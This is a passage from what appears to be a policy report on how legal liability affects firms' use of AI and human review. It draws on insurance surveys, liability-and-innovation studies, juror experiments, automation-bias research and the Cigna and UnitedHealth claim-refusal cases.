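The Geneva Association, whose members are the heads of insurance companies, did ask about liability separately from regulation and reputation. Its online survey in February 2025 covered 600 people who make or influence their organisations' insurance decisions, 100 each from China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*). Asked which generative AI risks they wanted insurance to cover, more than half chose cybersecurity. Liability to customers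 and suppliers came second, and risks to the firm's own operations came third.

People who buy insurance do worry about AI liability, but they were choosing what to insure, not explaining what they had decided against deploying. Jia and colleagues also report the obstacles that firms met or expected when introducing AI. The most common were a shortage of skilled staff (36.5%) and poor data (34.2%). The listed answers included cost, ethical concerns and resistance from staff or customers, but not legal liability or a lack of insurance, so a respondent whose firm had stopped a project for either reason would have had to choose "other".

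The survey also left out the firms that liability was most likely to have deterred, because it accepted only organisations that already used generative AI. A hospital that had rejected AI altogether for fear of malpractice claims, for example, could not take part.

More than 90% of respondents wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for their insurance to get it, though they had not seen its terms. Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. Insurers also have an interest in showing that customers want a new product.

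Even if the demand is real, it doesn't show that a lack of insurance kept firms from deploying AI. More than 60% of firms with over 50 employees believed that their existing policies already covered generative AI risks. The survey took place 11 months before Verisk's exclusions became available, so some may have been right. Demand for insurance was also highest in the United States and China, where respondents found AI most useful, so it seems to go with heavy use of AI rather than avoidance.

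A better survey would ask managers to name a project they had delayed, narrowed or cancelled, and whether they would have gone ahead if somebody else had agreed to pay every legal claim. If they said no, the obstacle was something other than liability. Managers might misremember or give the most respectable reason, so it would also help to look at what firms do when their liability changes.

### When more liability produces more invention

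Economists have studied changes in liability in other industries. Their research tests the common claim that liability stops companies from using new technology, though most of it measures invention or new products, not whether a firm keeps a person involved in a decision.

In a 1993 paper, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers that faced different product liability costs in the 1980s. Firms with higher costs generally spent more on research. They estimated that the average level of liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, though very high levels reduced it. Because liability makes a risky product more expensive to sell, it also makes a safer version more valuable. The study's main weakness is that it shows only a correlation. A company with complicated new products may have high insurance premiums and a large research budget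 without one causing the other.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a similar pattern among doctors in 2017. They compared American states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice with states that had not. Patents for medical devices fell significantly in the states that had reduced it. Many legal scholars would have expected the reforms to encourage new technology because, according to the Cato Institute, they feared that large damage awards discouraged innovation. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) explain that doctors who face more liability want devices that make injuries less likely, which gives inventors a reason to develop them.

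States that passed these reforms may have differed from the others in ways that also affected patenting, and patents don't measure how widely devices are used. But the result is relevant to AI because doctors are in much the same position as deployers. A hospital that pays for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to buy a more accurate one, so liability may improve AI systems rather than reduce their use.

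### The supplier that earned five cents

The strongest evidence that liability can discourage innovation comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in June 1990 after its implants began to break apart in patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

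In response, DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In a survey for the device makers' trade association, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared product liability suits. The association had an interest in legal protection for its members' suppliers, but the answers are more credible than a chief executive's general worries about AI because several large suppliers had left the market.

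Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier would leave instead of raising its price. Measure prices so that 1 is the most that any implant maker would pay for a unit of material. If the price is p, the supplier sells 1 − p units. If each unit also brings an expected legal cost of l, the supplier's profit is:

(p − l)(1 − p)

The most profitable price is (1 + l)/2, where l is the expected legal cost per unit. Without legal costs, the supplier charges 0.5 and sells 0.5 units. If l is 0.4, it charges 0.7 and sells 0.3. Once l reaches 1, no customer will pay enough to cover the legal risk, so the supplier leaves this market. Its much larger sales to carmakers and textile companies continue as before.

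Galasso and Luo measured the damage by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the other devices, and the gap grew as more suppliers withdrew. Liability for one company had reduced innovation by its customers, but patenting of polymers did not fall.

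Patients or doctors might have lost confidence in implants generally, which would also have discouraged inventors. To check this, the two economists compared American firms with foreign ones, which sold to similar customers but could more easily buy materials abroad. Patenting by American firms fell more, which makes the supply explanation fairly convincing, although the evidence comes from one unusual episode.

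In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they did not help design or make the implants. Patenting began to recover four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices had cost at least $4.1 billion a year. Their estimate does not subtract any benefit from fewer product failures.

A company can also give up a product it makes itself. Viscusi describes how the drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device. The device brought in only $11 million a year, and Searle discontinued it.

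### Lawsuits against the maker

Searle's reaction may not be typical of larger firms. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied 45 leading medical device companies between 1995 and 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the same category. Its competitors were also less likely to apply in that category, but the drop was smaller.

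The slowdown did not spread to other types of device, even closely related ones, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. Companies did not patent less during the lawsuits. The devices they introduced during or after the litigation seemed safer, because a smaller share of the problems reported with them involved death or injury.

Lawsuits often follow product defects, so some companies might have held back new versions because of the defect rather than the lawsuit. Galasso and Luo partly addressed this by using a 2008 Supreme Court decision that blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed the strictest federal review. The decision reduced lawsuits for reasons unrelated to any particular defect, and the results held. However, the sample contains only leading companies, so the results may not apply to start-ups, which might not survive seven years of litigation.

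One cause of the delay is that some courts let plaintiffs use a change in a product's design as evidence that the original was defective, so lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning anything during a case. A company facing a lawsuit over an unsupervised AI agent might hesitate to add a reviewer for the same reason.

### Small aircraft after 1994

American makers of small aircraft faced claims over every plane they had ever sold, including some from the 1930s. By the mid-1980s, they estimated that product liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 per new aircraft. Cessna and Beech stopped making the affected planes, and Piper went bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred product liability claims against makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was 18 years old.

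Aircraft shipments fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, then rose to 2,816 in 2000, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. Cessna resumed production. The watchdog, now the Government Accountability Office, considered the Act the biggest reason for the recovery, but also credited a strong economy and the growing popularity of shared ownership.

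This evidence only compares the years before and after the Act. Shipments tripled after Congress reduced liability, but reached only 16% of their earlier peak. Either the remaining liability was still a heavy burden, or much of the original decline had other causes.

The collapse in sales may also have made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to a 775% rise in liability costs between 1976 and 1986. Owners kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Liability probably caused less of the fall in sales than they estimate, since the early 1980s also brought a deep recession. But if an AI system makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, liability that delays it could cause harm in the same way.

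The Act also allowed a cleaner test of how liability affects the people who use a product. When a plane turned 18, its owner lost the right to sue the manufacturer, but the plane itself did not change. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used records of about 20,000 aircraft to compare planes under and over 18, before and after the Act. Owners who could no longer sue flew less often, flew less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

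The records did not show how many hours each plane flew, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from safer flying rather than less flying. Either way, the people in control took more care when nobody else would pay for their accidents. A deployer that expects the developer or an insurer to pay may likewise spend less on checking an AI agent's work. The comparison does not extend to a patient whose claim the agent refuses, because the patient has no control over the agent.

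### Which of these conditions AI agents meet

Companies seem most likely to abandon a product when possible legal costs are large compared with what they earn from it and a better design would not protect them. DuPont could not make jaw implants safer by improving its polymer, and Cessna could not redesign planes it had sold decades earlier. A company that depends on the product and can improve it is more likely to pause and then sell a safer version.

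The companies that supply AI models resemble DuPont in some ways. A few large firms sell the same general-purpose product to thousands of businesses, many of them start-ups that could not pay a large claim, so victims have a reason to sue the supplier. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw as DuPont did.

But DuPont gave up almost no revenue when it left the implant market, whereas an AI developer that stopped selling to businesses would lose much of its income. The developer can also improve its model and limit how customers use it. It is therefore more likely to restrict a few dangerous uses than to leave the market. Or it can require customers to have a person review the output, as Anthropic already does for some uses. Liability could then keep a human reviewer in place even if the deployer would rather not pay for one.

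Insurance would matter much more if AI developers copied the suppliers that stayed in the implant market. Many of those suppliers required the implant maker to promise to cover their legal losses and to prove that it had enough insurance or assets to do so. If AI developers demanded the same of their customers, a start-up whose insurer excluded AI might be unable to buy access to a model. At present, a start-up with such an exclusion is exposed to claims but can still deploy its agent.

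Claims over old products are probably a smaller problem for AI developers than they were for Cessna, because developers retire models after a few years. A contractor that uses AI to design railings is in a position closer to Cessna's, because a railing can outlast the software by decades.

The effect of liability also depends on its current level. Viscusi and Moore found that moderate liability costs encourage research, while very high costs discourage it. AI companies have settled several serious cases privately, so outsiders can't easily tell whether these companies' costs are moderate or very high. Liability will probably push large developers towards safer agents and discourage some start-ups from the riskiest uses.

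A firm can make an agent safer without adding human review. For example, a deployer that fears claims over mistaken payments could set a spending limit instead of hiring someone to approve each payment. A firm that does hire a reviewer can dismiss her once the software improves.

### AI products that companies restricted

Character.AI is the clearest recent example of a company restricting an AI product amid lawsuits. In October 2025, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, five months after a judge allowed Megan Garcia's product liability claims to proceed.

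Liability probably contributed to Character.AI's decision, but it is impossible to say how much. The company referred to news reports and questions from regulators, and senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors that same week. Character.AI removed teenagers from that part of the service instead of hiring staff to review millions of messages, which would have cost much more.

A few days later, Google restricted its Gemma model after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct against her, which she called defamation. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but still let developers use it in their own software. Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. A complaint from a senator carries political as well as legal risk, so this case does not isolate the effect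 of liability either.

In both cases a developer restricted a product that talked directly to the public. Neither involved a business keeping an employee involved in a decision because it feared a claim. Uber's return to two people in each test car comes closer, although Uber also faced pressure from regulators and bad publicity. Firms seldom have reason to announce that they shelved an AI project on their lawyers' or insurers' advice, so public cases tend to understate how often this happens.

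The new insurance exclusions could provide a test like the one provided by aircraft turning 18, because firms renew their yearly policies on different dates. If an insurer began adding an AI exclusion to every renewal in January 2026, a firm that renewed that month would lose its AI cover 11 months before a similar firm that renewed in December. Both could use the same AI models in the meantime, so a difference in how much they automated would be good evidence of the effect of losing cover. Researchers would need the insurer's records of which policies had the exclusion, proof that the firms knew about it, and the firms' records of which decisions still went to a person.

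## Experiments on blame and on catching errors

A firm that keeps a person involved in a decision because it fears liability still relies on what that person does. Researchers have run experiments to find out whom people blame when a decision made with AI goes wrong, and how often reviewers notice that the AI is wrong. These experiments give people the same case with one detail changed, such as whether a doctor followed an AI system's advice.

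### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a much higher one (4,500 mg). The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability. The results cover the 1,356 participants who passed comprehension checks and other screening.

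Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to jurors.

| What the doctor did | Americans, 2021 study | Americans, 2026 study | German public | German doctors |
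|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| High dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2021 study, going against the AI lowered the doctor's score by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the high dose instead of the standard one lowered it by only 0.68. Americans therefore minded a doctor who overruled the computer more than one who departed from standard practice. In the repeat, Americans' penalty for going against the AI fell to 0.42 points. The researchers had reworded the question, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean Americans have become less deferential to AI. The German public hardly penalised a doctor for going against the AI when the dose was high.

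Both papers conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI and may encourage them to follow its advice. That seems right for a doctor whose hospital already has the system. But every version of the story included an AI system, so the ratings can't show whether installing one would raise or lower a hospital's liability.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Michael Bernstein and colleagues included a condition without AI in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in another an abnormality in a patient's chest.

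In the brain case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, nearly 75% sided with the patient. When both had missed it and participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from 50% to a third. Bernstein suggests that without this information, people assume AI gets everything right.

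A follow-up with 282 participants tested whether it matters when the radiologist sees the AI's result. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged bleeding on the same kind of scan, but the radiologist saw none, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

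The second reading changed nothing for the patient, because the radiologist made the same mistake twice. It still cut the share of jurors who sided with the patient by 22 percentage points. Those jurors may have reasoned sensibly that two readings show more care than one. But a hospital could get the same protection from liability with a hurried first reading if the record showed only that it had taken place. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether reading twice helps the radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

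### Why liability can teach agreement

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, describes the incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

We can roughly estimate the size of this incentive. Suppose that patients who sue win 75% of the time if the reviewer overruled the AI and 50% of the time if the reviewer followed it. These figures match the brain-bleed results, although those results come from different kinds of error. Suppose also that a reviewer believes this patient has a 6% chance of being harmed if the reviewer follows the AI and a 5% chance if the reviewer overrules it. Overruling is better for the patient, but if every injured patient sues, the reviewer's chance of losing a lawsuit is 3% after following the AI and 3.75% after overruling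 it. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding a lost lawsuit would therefore follow the AI unless following it was more than 1.5 times as likely to harm the patient as overruling it.

If the reviewer had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the AI's, and patients then won only 53% of the time, overruling the AI would leave the reviewer with a 2.65% chance of losing in court. The reviewer's legal interest would again match the patient's. If real juries behave like these participants, this change in procedure could remove most of the incentive to agree with the AI.

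Agreeing with the AI can help patients. A radiologist who accepts more of its warnings will miss fewer bleeds, though more patients will go through unnecessary scans and anxiety. At a health insurer, however, agreeing with the AI leaves its wrong refusals in place.

These studies probably show the direction of jurors' reactions more reliably than their size. Participants answered after reading a short case description, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors. Most real malpractice cases settle, though lawyers negotiate settlements partly by guessing what a jury would do. The cases in the studies also begin after harm has occurred. If following the AI prevents enough harm, a reviewer who follows it will face fewer lawsuits, whatever jurors think of reviewers who disagree with it.

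### Blame shared with a machine

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) measured how a person's presence changes the blame on the machine and its maker, whereas the radiology studies measure the blame on the person. Participants read stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine.

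In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the backup, and blamed it about equally whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both made a mistake. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine, by 17 points in one study and 13 in another, on a 100-point scale.

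When a fully autonomous car hit the pedestrian, the car and its maker received an average blame score of 76. The score for the car and its maker fell to 60 when the car made the same mistake but a human backup also failed to act. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the gap. But the difference disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

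This is good evidence for Elish's moral crumple zone, at least in simple stories about cars. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries might put too little pressure on makers of cars with shared control and suggest that national safety rules may be necessary. The Benavides jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver but also imposed punitive damages on Tesla.

### How many errors people catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Much of the early research concerned aviation. Skitka's 1990s report for NASA, *Automation*, described an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. Half had a computer aid that told them when to respond to gauges and map positions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

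Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed the wrong instructions almost four times out of six, although Skitka had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. Overall, they still responded correctly to more events than the students without the aid, 88.7 compared with 83.7.

But someone who always obeyed the aid would have got 88 events right. The students corrected or avoided some of the aid's errors but lost nearly all of that benefit by mishandling events the aid got right. By that measure, their review added almost nothing, even though they were working hard.

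Later experiments found the same problem as the one from the 1990s, which alone would be weak evidence about today's AI. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard risk categories, with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell further, from 80% to 20%.

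Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Half the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no deliberate errors.

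People don't always defer to a machine. *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* found that participants overrode algorithmic advice when other evidence contradicted it. They were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, which is a different failure from automatic deference but a serious one in a reviewer who is supposed to prevent discrimination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

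### Reviewers who intervene and make things worse

A reviewer can also fail even when they don't defer too much. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the prediction unchanged, while others could adjust it. All could earn more for accuracy.

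People chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its prediction, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Being able to adjust the prediction also made them more confident in the results, but their adjustments slightly raised the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points.

These reviewers changed 63% of the predictions, but they changed the least accurate quarter slightly less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%), and by smaller amounts. One likely reason is that they had only the nine facts about each pupil that the model had used. If those facts made a weak pupil look strong, they distorted both the model's prediction and the reviewer's judgment. Effort doesn't help much when the reviewer has no information beyond what the system used. A nurse who can telephone the patient's surgeon is better able to catch an AI's mistake than one who sees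 only the file the AI was given.

Sele and Chugunova did not test experts, and participants never learned whether their adjustments had helped. Professionals who get regular feedback might do better. The loss in accuracy was also small. Still, the experiment shows that a firm can't assume a human reviewer will do no harm, and that offering one can persuade people to use a system more than they otherwise would.

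### Judging before seeing the advice

There is some evidence that a second reading without AI, which reduced blame in the radiology experiment, also reduces errors. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* simulated a system like one that Spanish officials use to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Wrong AI advice harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before making up their own minds.

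*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people who made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice relied on it to a more appropriate degree overall, but did not necessarily get better at telling which pieces of advice were wrong. A reviewer could therefore overrule the AI more often without choosing the right cases.

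An independent first judgment takes time, and a firm that requires one for every case loses much of what automation saves. Requiring one makes more sense for a few dangerous decisions, such as whether to give a stroke patient a drug that worsens bleeding.

### Errors that hardly ever appear

Nearly all these experiments contain far more AI errors than a working reviewer would see. The AI's suggestion was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch's experiment, and for half of the cases given to doctors in the Pakistani trial who received faulty advice. Researchers raise the error rate because a short session would otherwise produce too few errors to study. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* similarly used mammograms from 220 women with an unusually high share of cancers.

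If an AI system is wrong once in 500 decisions and a reviewer checks 50 a day, the reviewer sees an error about once every two working weeks. People tend to stop looking for things they rarely find, so the experiments may overstate how many errors reviewers catch at work. Short tasks also leave out boredom, but they leave out a professional's years of experience too.

The experiments also used older and simpler systems than firms use now. A better AI system makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, especially if the system writes a fluent justification for them. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) finds that research on automation bias in modern AI workplaces is still limited.

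### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

The experiments most relevant to liability vary what reviewers are held accountable for. In this research, accountability usually means pressure to justify a judgment, which is how Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla define it in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*.

In the best-known experiment, from 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made students accountable for different parts of a simulated flight task. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated aid more and showed less automation bias. This suggests that liability could improve review if it made reviewers answer for accuracy.

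Other studies have not found such a clear benefit. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, reported in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability did not significantly change performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had told them they would have to account for their performance. But this may be because careful pilots tend to feel accountable, in which case making other pilots feel accountable wouldn't make them more careful.

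In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with hiring software. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but it overrated two and underrated one for each job. One group received only basic instructions. Another learned that such systems make errors. A third learned that European law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

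Participants in the third group felt more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than those with basic instructions. Participants warned about errors opened more pages of detailed information, an average of 15 for the first job compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. Neither message led to better choices. The task was fairly easy, and every group chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, so there was little room to improve. The groups, of about 30 people each, may also have been too small to detect a modest effect of responsibility.

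Other evidence also supports using a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that people adopted less of an AI system's bias if they knew that it could be wrong. Reviewers who are only told that they are responsible don't learn what to look for, but a warning at least makes them aware that there are errors to find. Kupfer and colleagues suggest going further by planting errors in the system and pointing them out when reviewers miss them.

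### Accountability for the process or for the result

Kupfer and colleagues point to earlier research to explain their result on responsibility. That research suggests that people decide better when they have to answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability) than for how it turned out (outcome accountability). The explanation doesn't quite fit their own experiment, because they had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. It also fits poorly with the 2000 study, in which accountability for accuracy helped.

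The distinction matters for liability because negligence depends on the process and strict liability on the result. Shavell argued for strict liability because it rewards kinds of care that a court can't see. These experiments don't refute his argument, which concerns what a firm will pay for, not how an employee responds to pressure. A firm that pays for every error can still judge its reviewers by how they work. But if it just tells them they will be blamed for errors, the evidence gives little reason to expect better checking, and the studies of jurors suggest that reviewers may agree with the AI more.

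### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why a perfectly rational reviewer may follow an AI system that is less accurate than she is. Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right, and P_H the probability that she would be right if she worked the case out herself. She earns γ for a correct decision, loses β for a wrong one, and working the case out costs her λ in effort. She accepts the AI's answer when:

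P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose the effort is worth 5 cents to her and γ + β is 50 cents. She will accept advice that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than her own judgment. If liability raised β until the sum reached $5, she would accept a gap of only 1 point. Personal liability can therefore make her check more, as long as she pays the same penalty for an error whether she followed the AI or overruled it. If jurors punish errors more harshly when she overruled the AI, higher damages also raise the extra cost of disagreeing with it.

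Holstein and colleagues then tested ways of paying for independent judgment. They asked 180 people to identify distorted pictures within five minutes, with advice from an AI. Everyone could earn the same maximum. One group was paid only for correct answers. A second received part of its pay as a bonus for any correct answer they worked out themselves. A third could earn a larger bonus, but only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low.

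| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where people outperform the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every picture | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every picture greatly changed behaviour and slightly reduced accuracy. Participants often chose to solve a picture themselves and then entered the answer the AI had given. Some of those matches were honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they did this to collect the bonus. A flat insurance discount for having a reviewer could fail in the same way.

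The targeted bonus worked best where people could do better than the AI. But the overall improvement was only one percentage point, and participants in that group completed fewer pictures and reported more mental effort. The bonus also relied on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its errors, so it would give a reviewer no extra reason to question a mistake the AI made with high confidence.

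Financial incentives can also lead people to avoid information. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who used an AI system's predictions of whether borrowers would repay. When an explanation revealed that the system penalised women or borrowers who were not white, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. If a firm pays its reviewers for profitable decisions, they may therefore prefer not to know why the AI made those decisions.

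None of these experiments threatened anyone with a lawsuit, but a trial by Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, comes closer. Participants use an AI tool to forecast product demand, and the researchers vary whether the participant or a separate team is responsible for the tool's errors. A second experiment, with about 400 people, will separate three things that liability usually combines: who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether the user can challenge the AI's output. The trial is due to end in December 2027. If monitoring matters more than blame, a firm could improve its reviewers' work by auditing a sample of their decisions, without making them personally liable.

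## What human reviewers do in deployed systems

A reviewer at work has a queue, a manager and often a monthly target, conditions that a short experiment can't reproduce. Companies seldom publish records of how their reviewers behave, so most of the public evidence comes from leaks and lawsuits. This evidence probably over-represents bad reviewing, because careful reviewing rarely leads to a lawsuit.

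### Cigna's batches of refusals

In many American states, one of an insurer's doctors must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 how Cigna applied this rule to some cheap tests and procedures. Software called PxDx compared each claim with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna would cover that test or procedure. If the claim didn't match the list, it went to a company doctor for refusal. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said signing fifty took ten seconds.

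Cigna's records showed more than 300,000 such refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna expected its doctors to spend four minutes on each request to approve treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Some doctors complained that even that was too little time to do a good job. At four minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have kept nearly 60 doctors busy full time for the two months.

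Alan Muney, the doctor who led the design of Cigna's system, told ProPublica that the company used to pay many cheap claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. Former executives said a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the system's list and expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review could easily have cost more than that. The duty to have a doctor review each refusal had therefore protected patients by making small refusals unprofitable. Patients lost that protection when doctors signed refusals in batches, though the letters still carried a doctor's name.

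None of this shows how many of the refusals were wrong. Many of the mismatched claims may have been for tests that the patients didn't need. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would reveal few of the errors. One patient who appealed, himself a doctor, got Cigna to pay for a $350 vitamin D test after an outside reviewer found, seven months after the test, that it was necessary. ProPublica reported that the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, cited a group of refusals of which about 80% were overturned. Those were refusals to approve treatment in advance, though, which is a different process.

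Cigna called the original report "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. It also said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In its answer to the lawsuit that followed, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

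Federal judge Dale Drozd in California let part of that lawsuit proceed in March 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), he found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to claim the benefits themselves. Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three plaintiffs whose claims, by Cigna's account, had never gone through PxDx. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask in October to sue on behalf of a wider class and that Cigna respond in January 2027. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. No court has yet decided whether the batches were legal.

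### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's case is harder to judge because the company says that doctors make the coverage decisions. Its nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, based on about six million earlier patients. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken's estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the tool was used in place of doctors to make these decisions.

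UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve a stay but can't refuse one. If they are unsure, they pass the case to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on the nH Predict tool. Coordinators use the tool to plan for the patient's discharge and to help choose when to check whether the stay is still necessary. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth company, likewise called the tool a guide for families and caregivers in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

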